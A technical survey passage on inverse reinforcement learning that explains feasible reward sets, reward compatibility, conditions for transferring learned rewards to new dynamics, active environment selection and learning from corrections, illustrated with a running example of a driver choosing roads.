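Suppose the driver starts at a random one of S road junctions and chooses once between the coast road and the inland road. The only feature is 1 for the coast road and 0 for the inland road, at every junction. A linear reward is then a single number $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The coast road earns her $\theta$ and the inland road earns her 0.

The first of $S+1$ possible experts always takes the coast road, which is optimal whenever $\theta \geq 0$, so her feasible set is $[0, 1]$. Each of the others takes the inland road at one junction and the coast road everywhere else. The coast road is optimal only if $\theta \geq 0$ and the inland road only if $\theta \leq 0$, so the feasible set for each of these experts is $\{0\}$. The Hausdorff distance between $[0, 1]$ and $\{0\}$ is 1.

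If the expert always takes the coast road and the learner makes fewer than S queries, the learner leaves at least one junction unchecked. An expert who takes the coast road everywhere except that junction would have given the same answers, so the learner has to return the same set for both experts. No set is closer than 1/2 to both experts' sets, so the learner is badly wrong about at least one of them. Preventing this requires a query at every junction.

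A learner that chooses junctions at random and may fail with probability $\delta$ can do slightly better, since it may happen to check the right one. By the same argument, it still needs at least $(1-2\delta)S$ queries, which is 90% of the junctions when $\delta$ = 0.05. This holds even under the easiest possible conditions, with a deterministic expert who will answer at any junction the learner names. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same result for linear mixture models, another standard way of handling large problems, and for slightly suboptimal experts.

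With a million junctions, all equally likely as starting points, the theorem requires a million expert queries. Suppose the driver takes the coast road at every junction but one, and a learner that has missed the exception always takes the coast road. Their choices differ on one trip in a million, so their returns differ by $|\theta|$/1,000,000, which is at most a millionth whatever $\theta$ is. But the exception reduces the feasible set from every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 to $\theta = 0$ alone. A learner that hasn't checked that junction can't tell whether the driver is indifferent or likes the coast road by some unknown amount, and checking it shows that she is indifferent.

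The dramatic change comes from assuming that she never makes a mistake. Someone who saw her take the coast road 999,999 times would probably think that she preferred it and had once taken a wrong turn. The feasible set rules out that explanation because it excludes any reward that her behaviour doesn't fit exactly, whether her behaviour contradicts it once or everywhere.

### Reward compatibility

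Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a scale. For any reward $r$, they measure how far the expert would fall short of the best possible return if $r$ were her reward:

$$\bar{C}(r) = \max_{\pi} J_P(\pi, r) - J_P(\pi^E, r).$$

They call this "(non)compatibility", because a smaller number means a better fit. The feasible set consists of the rewards for which it is zero.

In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup. Another differs only in giving 0 for the muffin. Neither is feasible, because under both the expert should have eaten the cake. But her choice loses only 0.01 under the first reward, compared with 1 under the second. If the first reward gave 1 to the soup and 0 to the cake instead, its score would still be 0.01. This is reasonable, since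 her choosing the muffin doesn't show which of the other two she prefers.

For the driver with one exception among a million junctions, $\theta = 1$ has a score of 0.000001 and $\theta = -1$ a score of 0.999999. The learner can now tell these rewards apart without finding the exception. It only needs to estimate the share of trips on which she takes the coast road, because her return is $\theta$ times that share and the best possible return is the larger of $\theta$ and 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 trips are enough to score every $\theta$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

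This scale turns inverse reinforcement learning into a classification problem. Instead of trying to return an infinite set, the algorithm takes one candidate reward and says whether its score is below a chosen threshold. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, works as follows:

1. Explore the environment without a reward, collecting enough data to plan well for any reward that comes later.
2. Given a candidate reward, estimate the expert's return by averaging the reward over her demonstrations.
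3. Use the exploration data to estimate the best possible return under the same reward.
4. Subtract the expert's return from the best one, and accept the candidate if the difference is below the threshold.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate reward's estimated score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true score. The algorithm can then misclassify only rewards whose true score is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. Raising the threshold by $\varepsilon$ ensures that the algorithm accepts every reward it should, but also lets it accept some that it shouldn't. Lowering the threshold by $\varepsilon$ ensures that it accepts only rewards it should, but it may miss some of them.

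For a problem with a table of S states and A actions, the exploration takes

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(S + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

trajectories. In a linear Markov decision process with $d$ features, it takes $\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^5d}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$, which doesn't depend on S at all. The rate for tables looks the same as that of US-IRL, but it counts whole trajectories instead of single steps, and $\varepsilon$ is an error in return instead of an error in each entry of the reward. Neither rate includes the expert's demonstrations. For a single candidate reward between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of $8H^2\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, whatever the number of states. Scoring many candidates at once takes more, depending on how varied they are.

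CATY-IRL needs less data because it solves an easier problem. Constant rewards, including zero, make every policy optimal, so they always score 0 and CATY-IRL should accept them whatever the demonstrations show. In the muffin example, a reward of 0 for all three foods fits better than rewards of 0.99, 1 and 0, even though the all-zero reward gives the expert no reason to choose the muffin. A low score therefore means only that a reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour.

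## When does a recovered reward work under new dynamics?

CATY-IRL's scores measure how well a reward fits the expert's behaviour in the environment where she acted. Even with unlimited demonstrations, a good fit there doesn't bound the transfer error, which is the true return lost by using the reward under new dynamics.

### Why one environment is not enough

The driver from the earlier example divides her time between the beach and the town, and always has a 0.8 probability of choosing the action that puts her at the beach for the next hour. Two of the rewards that explain her behaviour perfectly are Reward A, which is the logarithm of her policy, and Reward B, which gives 1.54 for each hour at the beach. Suppose the effects of her two actions are swapped, so that staying takes her to the other place and driving leaves her where she is. A learner that optimises Reward B adapts and still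 spends 80% of its hours at the beach, but one that optimises Reward A keeps choosing the same actions as before and so spends 80% of its hours in town. If Reward B is the driver's own, the learner that optimises Reward A gets 8.3 less return than the other.

Reward A, the logarithm of the expert's policy, leads to the same policy under all dynamics because its value function is zero in every state, regardless of where actions lead. A learner that uses this reward therefore gains nothing over one that clones the expert.

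To rule out such failures, the learner has to know the reward almost completely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a reward recovered from soft-optimal experts transfers exactly to a "full-dimensional" set of dynamics if and only if it equals the expert's reward up to a constant. A set is full-dimensional if it contains some dynamics $P$ and all dynamics with transition probabilities sufficiently close to those of $P$.

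Let $b(s,a)$ be the difference between the recovered reward and the expert's. A constant $b$ never affects behaviour, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Any other $b$ changes behaviour under some dynamics. Under the original dynamics $P$, $b$ leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when it is potential shaping, so that $b(s,a) = c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[c(s')]$ for some function $c$. Suppose the transition probabilities of one action in one state then change. The equations for the remaining actions still hold and determine $c$, so $c$ must stay the same. The equation for the altered action therefore fails unless the change preserves the average of $c(s')$. Only a constant $c$ satisfies the equation after every such change, and $b$ is then constant too.

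### Impossibility results for new dynamics and new discount factors

Skalse and Abate reach a harsher conclusion by letting the reward depend on the next state as well. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to move right will move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for any of the three rightward moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, which also averages to 1. If both rewards give leftward moves the same values with the signs reversed, and give 0 for moving straight up or down, it is impossible to distinguish them from behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first rewards the agent for going right and the second rewards it for going left.

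Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, designed to give upper and lower bounds on how much return a learner can lose by optimising one instead of the other. They prove that the set of rewards that explain an expert in one environment has a diameter of 1, the largest possible, under any other dynamics. This holds for strictly optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts, even if the two environments differ only slightly and in a single state.

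A slight difference in the dynamics can do so much damage because nothing limits the size of the rewards. Suppose the left road at the fork reaches the beach with probability 0.8 and the jam with probability 0.2. A prize of 200 for arriving at the beach and a fine of 800 for arriving in the jam cancel on average, so we can't tell from the driver's behaviour whether they are part of her reward. If the probability of reaching the beach rises to 0.81, the prize and fine together add 10 to the value of turning left. If they were a hundred times larger, they would add 1,000 and outweigh everything else she might care about. Knowing that her rewards lie between −1 and 1 rules out such cases.

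Changing the discount factor causes the same problem. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, receiving 90 now and repaying 100 an hour later is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the expert behaves the same with or without the loan. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, the loan is worth −5. Skalse and Abate use an environment in which the agent can go straight to a final state or stop at an intermediate one first. A large enough loan attached to the stop can make the detour look very good or very bad under the new discount factor without changing the expert's behaviour under the old one. They prove that the diameter is again 1 for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next.

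### Watching the expert in a second environment

A learner can rule out more rewards by watching the same expert under different dynamics. Suppose roadworks between the beach and the town let only one drive in ten get through. Under Reward A, the driver would still choose the action that favours the beach with probability 0.8, but under Reward B that probability would be 0.67, because her choice now has less influence on where she ends up. A learner that knows her policy before and during the roadworks can therefore tell the two rewards apart.

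Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments can identify the reward up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues (2022) gave a condition for checking whether two particular environments are enough. Let $P^0$ and $P^1$ be the tables of transition probabilities, with one row for each state and action and one column for each next state. Let $E$ be the table of the same shape that copies a state's value to each of its actions. Multiplying $E - \gamma P$ by a function $c$ of the state gives the shaping term $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[c(s')]$. The condition is

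$$\operatorname{rank}\left[\,E - \gamma P^0, \;\; E - \gamma P^1\,\right] = 2S - 1.$$

The combined table has $2S$ columns. A change to the reward is undetectable in both environments only if it is a shaping term in each, and every such change corresponds to a linear dependence among the columns. Adding a constant to the reward is always such a change, so the rank is at most $2S - 1$. The rank equals $2S - 1$ when constants are the only undetectable changes. The driver's two environments meet this condition, with a rank of 3.

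Two environments can differ a lot and still fail the condition. For example, the driver might spend the next hour in town with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, whatever she does. Moving from one to the other shifts the average of $c(s')$ by the same amount for every state and action, which only adds a constant to each shaping term. Exactly the same changes to the reward are therefore undetectable in both environments.

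The condition also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it also depends on the next state, we can learn at most two averages of an action's possible rewards from two environments. With three or more possible next states, these two averages may not determine the average in a third environment, where the next states can have different probabilities.

### A reward that fits two experts and fails in a third environment

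The rank condition guarantees transfer if the learner knows both policies exactly. With finitely many demonstrations, the learner knows them only approximately, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct an example in which a small error has serious consequences.

In terms of the driver, it has two places, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. She starts in either place with equal probability, and her true reward is 1 for each hour at the beach. She acts in two environments:

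- In the first, she spends the next hour in town with probability 0.75 whatever she does.
- In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that choosing to stay when she is already in town raises it to $0.25 + x$.

The rank condition holds for every positive $x$, however small. Suppose the learner gets the sign wrong and infers a reward of −1 for each hour at the beach.

In the first environment, her choices make no difference to where she goes, so she picks each action half the time. A driver who hated the beach would do the same, so the wrong reward fits her behaviour perfectly. In the second environment, only her choice in town makes a difference, and the difference is small. With $x$ = 0.1, she chooses to stay in town 47.6% of the time, whereas a driver who hated the beach would stay 52.4% of the time. Measured by the wrong reward, her behaviour in the second environment is only 0.013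 below the optimum.

In a third environment, she has full control while she is in town. Staying keeps her there, driving takes her to the beach, and once she arrives she never leaves. Under her true reward she would leave town with probability 0.79 each hour. The learner, believing that the beach is bad, leaves with probability 0.04 and takes 24 hours on average to get there. From town, this lowers the return from 15.5 to 5.9, including the bonus for randomness. If the learner starts at the beach it loses nothing, so the average loss is 4.81. (On the scale of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorems, which multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, this is 0.48. Their printed formula for the third environment gives her the choice at the beach instead of in town, which would lead to a loss of 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

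The loss in the third environment is nearly 400 times the shortfall in the second. More data would eventually reveal the mistake. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 3,300 observations of her choices in town are enough to distinguish 47.6% from 52.4% with 95% confidence. With $x$ = 0.01, the same bound requires about 360,000. The rank condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't indicate how much more data the second case needs.

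### Measuring the angle between two environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the two environments are. For each environment, the changes to the reward that the expert's behaviour can't reveal form an $S$-dimensional plane in the space of all rewards. Principal angles describe how two such planes are oriented relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used, until no directions remain.

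The first angle is always zero because both planes contain the constants. The second angle, $\theta$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and the larger it is, the further the condition is from failing. In the driver example, $\theta$ is about 3.8 degrees for $x$ = 0.1 and 0.4 degrees for $x$ = 0.01.

Suppose each environment confines the reward to a strip around a line. If the two lines cross at a right angle, the strips overlap in a small square. If the lines are almost parallel, the overlap is a long, thin diamond, and a reward at its far end fits both environments even though it is far from the true reward. If the lines cross at an angle $\theta$ and each strip extends a distance $w$ on either side of its line, the far end is $w/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the centre.

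To turn this picture into a theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour need to convert between losses in return and distances between rewards. Let $d_P(r, \hat{r})$ be the distance between two rewards after removing any difference due to potential shaping under dynamics $P$. They prove that optimising one of the rewards when the other is correct costs at least $\ell\, d_P(r,\hat{r})^2$ and at most $u\, d_P(r,\hat{r})^2$, for constants $\ell$ and $u$ that depend on the problem. If both experts are within $\hat{\varepsilon}$ of optimal under the recovered reward, the proof goes as follows:

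1. By the lower bound, the recovered reward is within $\sqrt{\hat{\varepsilon}/\ell}$ of the true one in each environment, up to shaping.
2. By the geometry of the strips, the two rewards are within $\sqrt{\hat{\varepsilon}/\ell}\,/\sin(\theta/2)$ of each other, up to a constant.
3. A constant is harmless under any dynamics, so the upper bound limits the loss in every environment.

The transfer error under any dynamics is therefore at most

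$$\varepsilon = \frac{u}{\ell} \cdot \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}.$$

With $\theta$ = 3.8 degrees, the angle alone multiplies the error by about 900. The ratio $u/\ell$ contributes much more, because it includes a factor of $\exp\left(\frac{2R}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ the temperature. For $R$ = 1, $\beta$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, this is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The factor arises because a soft-optimal expert may take a bad action with a probability that is exponentially small in the value it loses. If the action is that rare, making it somewhat better or worse barely changes her behaviour, so her behaviour is weak evidence about its reward.

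For the driver example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the constants combine to give a multiplier of about $10^{21}$. To guarantee even a modest transfer error, the recovered reward would have to fit both experts to within about $10^{-22}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also analyse an algorithm for finding a reward that fits several experts at once. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with $1/\hat{\varepsilon}^2$, so the guarantee would require more than $10^{40}$ demonstrations. If the experts' bonus is Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, the exponential factor becomes polynomial, but the multiplier for the same example is still about $10^{15}$.

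Transfer may still work despite these numbers, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for the worst case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether the constants can be smaller. In the driver example, the wrong sign multiplied the error by about 400, not $10^{21}$. The theorem is useful mainly for showing the role of the angle, which can be calculated from the two sets of transition probabilities before collecting any demonstrations. If these probabilities are estimates, the error in $\sin\theta$ is at most proportional to the error in them.

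### Transfer to a nearby environment

A reward learned from one expert can still be useful if the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that its transfer error under dynamics $P$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_P = 4u \max\left\{\frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\ell},\; D^2 \sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards the learner considers possible, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. For transfer to arbitrary dynamics, then, the learner wants its two experts in very different environments, whereas a learner with a single expert wants the new environment to be as similar as possible to hers.

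This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's impossibility result because $D$ limits the size of the rewards, which rules out enormous prizes and fines that cancel. But the dynamics can change only slightly. In a problem like the driver's, with two places, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound keeps the loss below 1 only if $\theta_{\max}$ is less than about 0.07 degrees. The transition probabilities alone can guarantee this only if those of a single action change by no more than about 0.0001.

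Both theorems depend on the experts' bonus for randomness. Without it, a strictly optimal expert may behave identically under two very different rewards, so there is no lower bound $\ell$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for such experts without further restrictions. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021) makes a specific assumption about the feasible reward sets. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* extends the guarantees for its offline and online algorithms to a new environment if it is similar enough to the original. Hao and colleagues (2026) instead work with one source and one given target, and require the source data to cover the situations that arise in the target.

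### An experiment with wind

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how the angle $\theta$ matters on a 36-cell grid where the agent can move in four directions. Wind sometimes pushes the agent one cell further, north in one expert's environment and east in the other's. The probability of a push ranges from 0.01 to 1. When this probability is low, the two environments are nearly the same and $\theta$ is small.

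For each of ten randomly generated rewards, they recorded between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert. They then optimised the recovered reward in two new environments. In one, the wind blew south at full strength. In the other there was no wind, but each action moved the agent in a different direction from before, much like the driver's swapped actions.

Stronger wind in the experts' environments brought the recovered reward closer to the true one and reduced the transfer error in both new environments. The effect was larger when the actions had changed direction. With a small angle, the result depended heavily on the algorithm's initial reward, as expected if many rewards fit the demonstrations almost equally well. The experiment also took a very large number of demonstrations for such a small grid. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, since the algorithm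 tries to match how often the expert takes each action in each cell, and suggest restricting the reward to fewer dimensions. The results support the predicted direction of the effect but don't test the size of the constants.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing the learner's environments, with a guarantee on the transfer error. It is meant for settings where changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration.

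The learner has a finite list of environments and knows the dynamics of each. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks one environment and observes $m$ demonstrations there. The expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature, and her reward is a weighted sum of known features. The goal is to find a reward that works well in every environment on the list.

Villin and colleagues measure what an environment $P$ can reveal by a matrix $I_P$, the second derivative of the optimal return with respect to the weights. For a change $v$ in the weights, the number $v^\top I_P\, v$ shows how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond. It is zero if the change is potential shaping, or if it affects only states she can't reach. Adding up these matrices over the first $k$ rounds gives the accumulated information $I_k$. The information gain of an environment is

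$$g_k(P) = \max_{v} \frac{v^\top I_P\, v}{v^\top I_k\, v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the changes that at least one environment on the list can reveal. The gain is large if behaviour in $P$ is sensitive to some part of the reward about which the learner still knows little.

An environment with a high gain is informative, but the current reward is also likely to fail there, because behaviour in it depends on parts of the reward that the learner hasn't yet identified. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the transfer error in $P$ is at most proportional to $g_k(P)$. Querying the expert in the environment with the highest gain therefore reduces the largest of these bounds.

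Calculating the gain requires the true weights, which the learner is trying to find. The method gets around this in two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, the learner cycles through all the environments on the list until its estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. In the active phase, it uses the current estimate to calculate each gain, queries the expert in the environment with the highest one, and updates the estimate.

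If the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and $m$ isn't too large, the transfer error in every environment on the list is, with high probability, at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}\right).$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of reward dimensions that the listed environments can together reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar quantity that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. Halving the loss in return takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound. The rate is faster because the error in the weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nm}$, and the loss in return is proportional to the square of that error.

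With active selection, the number of environments on the list affects only the length of the warm-up. If the learner instead keeps cycling through the list, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of $d_U$. With 100 environments and $d_U = 20$, active selection lowers the bound by a factor of five.

But the guarantee takes effect only after a very long warm-up. The required information grows with the fourth power of the horizon. With 20 steps, a temperature of 1, features of length at most 1 and one demonstration per round, this requirement implies a warm-up of at least 35,000 rounds. Villin and colleagues' main comparisons use 100 rounds, of which about a third are warm-up, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

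For environments outside the list, the bound has an additional term that no number of demonstrations can reduce. It covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but can't be identified from any environment on the list, so only a better list can reduce it. For example, if the driver can't reach the mountains in any listed environment, her demonstrations can't show whether she would enjoy them, and a learner that later has to choose between a beach road and a mountain road must guess.

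### What active selection achieved in experiments

Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and controlled the principal angles between them. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them did not help, and imitation did about as well as learning a reward. As the environments became more varied, methods that used expert demonstrations from only one of them stopped improving.

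The table gives each method's largest loss in return across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. Losses are multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly varied" lists, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments. In the "unevenly varied" lists, they transferred well between some pairs and poorly between others. Environment design, an earlier method by Buening and colleagues (2024), looks for environments where the current reward is likely to perform worst. Robust imitation trains a single policy to imitate experts from several environments.

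| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

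On both kinds of list, learning a reward from one environment led to larger losses than cloning the expert there, although people often justify inverse reinforcement learning by the hope that a reward will transfer better than a policy. With the evenly varied lists, most of the improvement came from watching the expert in several environments. Even robust imitation, which doesn't adapt its policy to the new dynamics, did far better than either method that used only one. Careful selection mattered more with the unevenly varied lists, where cycling used many of its demonstrations in environments from which little more could be learned. Active selection there concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others, and on the one that differed most from the rest.

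In another test, the expert moved through 49-cell mazes with three goals of different values. The list contained 100 mazes with randomly placed walls. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. Only the version without a warm-up achieved the fivefold saving, and Villin and colleagues have no proof that this version will gather enough information for their guarantee to apply. They suggest that it may work because it starts with environments that reveal something new anyway.

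The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the cells she can reach. In a solvable maze, she would head for a goal and reveal much less about the cells along the way.

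## Can a learner do well on new tasks without identifying the reward?

A learner often needs much less than a reward that works under all dynamics. Suppose the driver at the fork has a reward that depends only on where she spends each hour. A learner that has watched her turn left knows only that she likes the beach at least as much as the jam. If roadworks then make the right road more likely to lead to the beach, turning right is optimal under every reward that fits her behaviour, so the learner can choose correctly without knowing which of those rewards is hers.

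### Learning from corrections

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person's reward in task $t$ is $\theta^* + R_t$. The unknown part $\theta^*$ is the same in every task and covers general concerns such as courtesy to pedestrians. The known part $R_t$ is specific to the task, such as a reward for parking successfully. Both depend only on the state, and the entries of $\theta^*$ lie between −1 and 1. Each task can have its own dynamics, which the learner knows.

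A learner that can design the tasks can find $\theta^*$ by binary search. It gives every state two actions: stay there, or move permanently to a reference state with a reward of 0. If the expert stays in state $s$, $\theta^*(s) + R_t(s)$ is at least 0, and if she moves, it is at most 0. By adjusting $R_t$, the learner can halve the range of possible values for every state with each demonstration. Four demonstrations determine every entry to within 0.0625, however many states there are. But each demonstration shows her choice in every state, so the number of expert queries still grows with S. The learner also needs complete freedom to design tasks, whereas active choice of dynamics only requires a list of environments to choose from.

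An adversary who picks the tasks can prevent identification by repeating the same one forever. For this case Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes instead. Each task goes as follows:

1. The learner sees the dynamics and $R_t$, and proposes a policy.
2. The person checks whether its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Returns are averages per step.
3. If it isn't, this counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates an optimal policy.

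The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains $\theta^*$ and plans as if the centre $c$ were the true reward. Let $x$ list how often the proposed policy visits each state, and let $x^*$ do the same for the policy she demonstrates. After a mistake, the learner knows that

$$(\theta^* + R_t) \cdot (x^* - x) > \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad (c + R_t) \cdot (x^* - x) \leq 0.$$

The first inequality holds because the proposal was clearly worse under her reward, and the second because the proposal was optimal under the learner's estimate. Subtracting them removes $R_t$ and leaves $(\theta^* - c) \cdot (x^* - x) > \varepsilon$. So the true reward lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half of the ellipsoid, draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and moves its estimate to the new centre.

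With $d$ unknown entries, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink forever, because no cut removes a candidate whose entries are all within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true ones. Comparing the initial volume with the smallest possible one shows that the learner makes at most

$$2d(d+1) \ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, however many tasks it faces. If the reward is linear in known features, $d$ is the number of features instead of the number of states.

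### What two mistakes reveal

Suppose a learner picks routes for the driver, who values the coast road at 0.8, the route through town at −0.4 and the motorway at 0. The learner knows only the motorway's value and starts from an estimate of (0, 0) for coast and town. With $d$ = 2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, it will make at most 48 mistakes.

On the first trip, the options are the coast and the town, where she has an errand worth 0.2. The learner chooses the town. She prefers the coast by 1.0 and corrects the choice, so the learner discards every candidate reward under which the town is worth more than the coast. Its estimate moves to (0.33, −0.33). The coast must also outweigh the errand, which would justify a deeper cut, but the algorithm always cuts through the centre.

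On the second trip, the options are the motorway and the coast, which now has a toll of 0.5. The learner estimates the coast's value at 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17 and picks the motorway. The coast is still worth 0.3 to the driver after the toll, so she corrects the learner again. The learner discards every candidate under which the coast is worth less than 0.33 before the toll, and its estimate moves to (0.78, −0.11).

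With this estimate, a wrong choice between coast and motorway loses at most about 0.02 in reward, whatever the toll. The learner's value for the town is still off by 0.29. If no later route goes through town, this error will never affect a choice, so she will never lose reward from it or correct it. If a later trip offers a route through town with another errand worth 0.2, the learner will wrongly prefer that route to the motorway, and she will correct the choice. The limit of 48 already includes such mistakes.

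The learner also doesn't need to know any part of the reward that adds the same amount to the return of every available policy, as potential shaping does. Amin and colleagues also prove a converse, that if no possible task could cause the learner to make another mistake, its estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^*$ in every entry. A learner therefore needs to identify the reward only if it has to be ready for every possible task.

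However, the person has to judge every proposal, and the number of corrections can be large. For $d$ = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the upper bound is about 121,000. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ by setting $R_t$ so that the learner has to guess about one entry at a time. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, the upper bound rises to roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. In that version, she starts her demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, since a trajectory from the usual starting point might never reach it.

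### Limiting the total loss

Losses below $\varepsilon$ don't count as mistakes, but they can accumulate. A million tasks with a loss of 0.1 each would add up to a loss of 100,000 without a correction. Research on online inverse linear optimization bounds this total instead. In each round, the learner recommends one of several options and then sees the expert's choice. Each option is a vector of $d$ features, the hidden weights form another $d$-dimensional vector, and all these vectors have length at most 1.

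*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) proved that a learner can keep its total loss over $T$ rounds from growing faster than $d^4 \ln T$. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) gave an efficient algorithm whose total loss is at most proportional to $d$, even over infinitely many rounds. An AI system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that paper's main result with no human input beyond the initial prompt. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, October 2026) reduced the limit to $13\sqrt{d}$, also with an efficient algorithm. With 100 features ($d = 100$), the learner loses less than 130 in total, however many rounds there are.

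No algorithm can improve on the growth rate. Suppose each weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random, and the right choice in each round depends on a different weight. The learner is wrong half the time and loses $2/\sqrt{d}$ with each mistake, so it loses $\sqrt{d}$ on average over $d$ rounds.

The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues uses the same kind of inequality as the ellipsoid method but doesn't discard any candidates. After each disagreement, it moves its estimate towards the side where the true weights lie, taking smaller steps in directions it has already explored. If the estimate later moves far along one of those directions, it allows larger steps in that direction again.

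Known task rewards cancel in this analysis too, so the result also applies to the setting of Amin and colleagues. After adjusting for their different scaling, it implies at most $12.75\,d/\varepsilon$ mistakes. For $d$ = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 this is 12,750, about a tenth of the earlier limit. With the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, the ellipsoid method has the better guarantee, at most 214,000 mistakes compared with 1.3 million. Sakaue (2026) points out in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that a limit on total loss allows infinitely many tiny losses, so the learner may never stop making suboptimal choices.

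*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem for language models. Each question is a new task, and the unknown reward determines which answers are correct. A maths problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording, and the learner needs only one. If the demonstrator is always right and the true reward belongs to a known finite class $\mathcal{R}$, the number of demonstrations needed grows as $\ln|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed loss in accuracy. This number doesn't depend on how many correct answers each question has. Behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss can fail under the same assumptions because it is trained to copy the demonstrator's preferences among correct answers.

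### Planning for the worst compatible reward

Sometimes nobody is available to correct the learner, and it has to plan with the data it has. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest. Under new dynamics $P'$, with $\mathcal{R}$ now standing for the rewards that fit the data, this loss is

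$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \left[ \max_{\pi'} J_{P'}(\pi', r) - J_{P'}(\pi, r) \right].$$

They call it the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. In the roadworks example it is zero.

Now suppose the driver can spend two hours at the beach or in the mountains, and the learner has never seen her go to either. Each place is worth between 0 and 1 per hour. Committing to one place could lose 2 compared with the better choice, but tossing a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no policy has a lower worst case. If a possible average loss of 1 is too much, the learner needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

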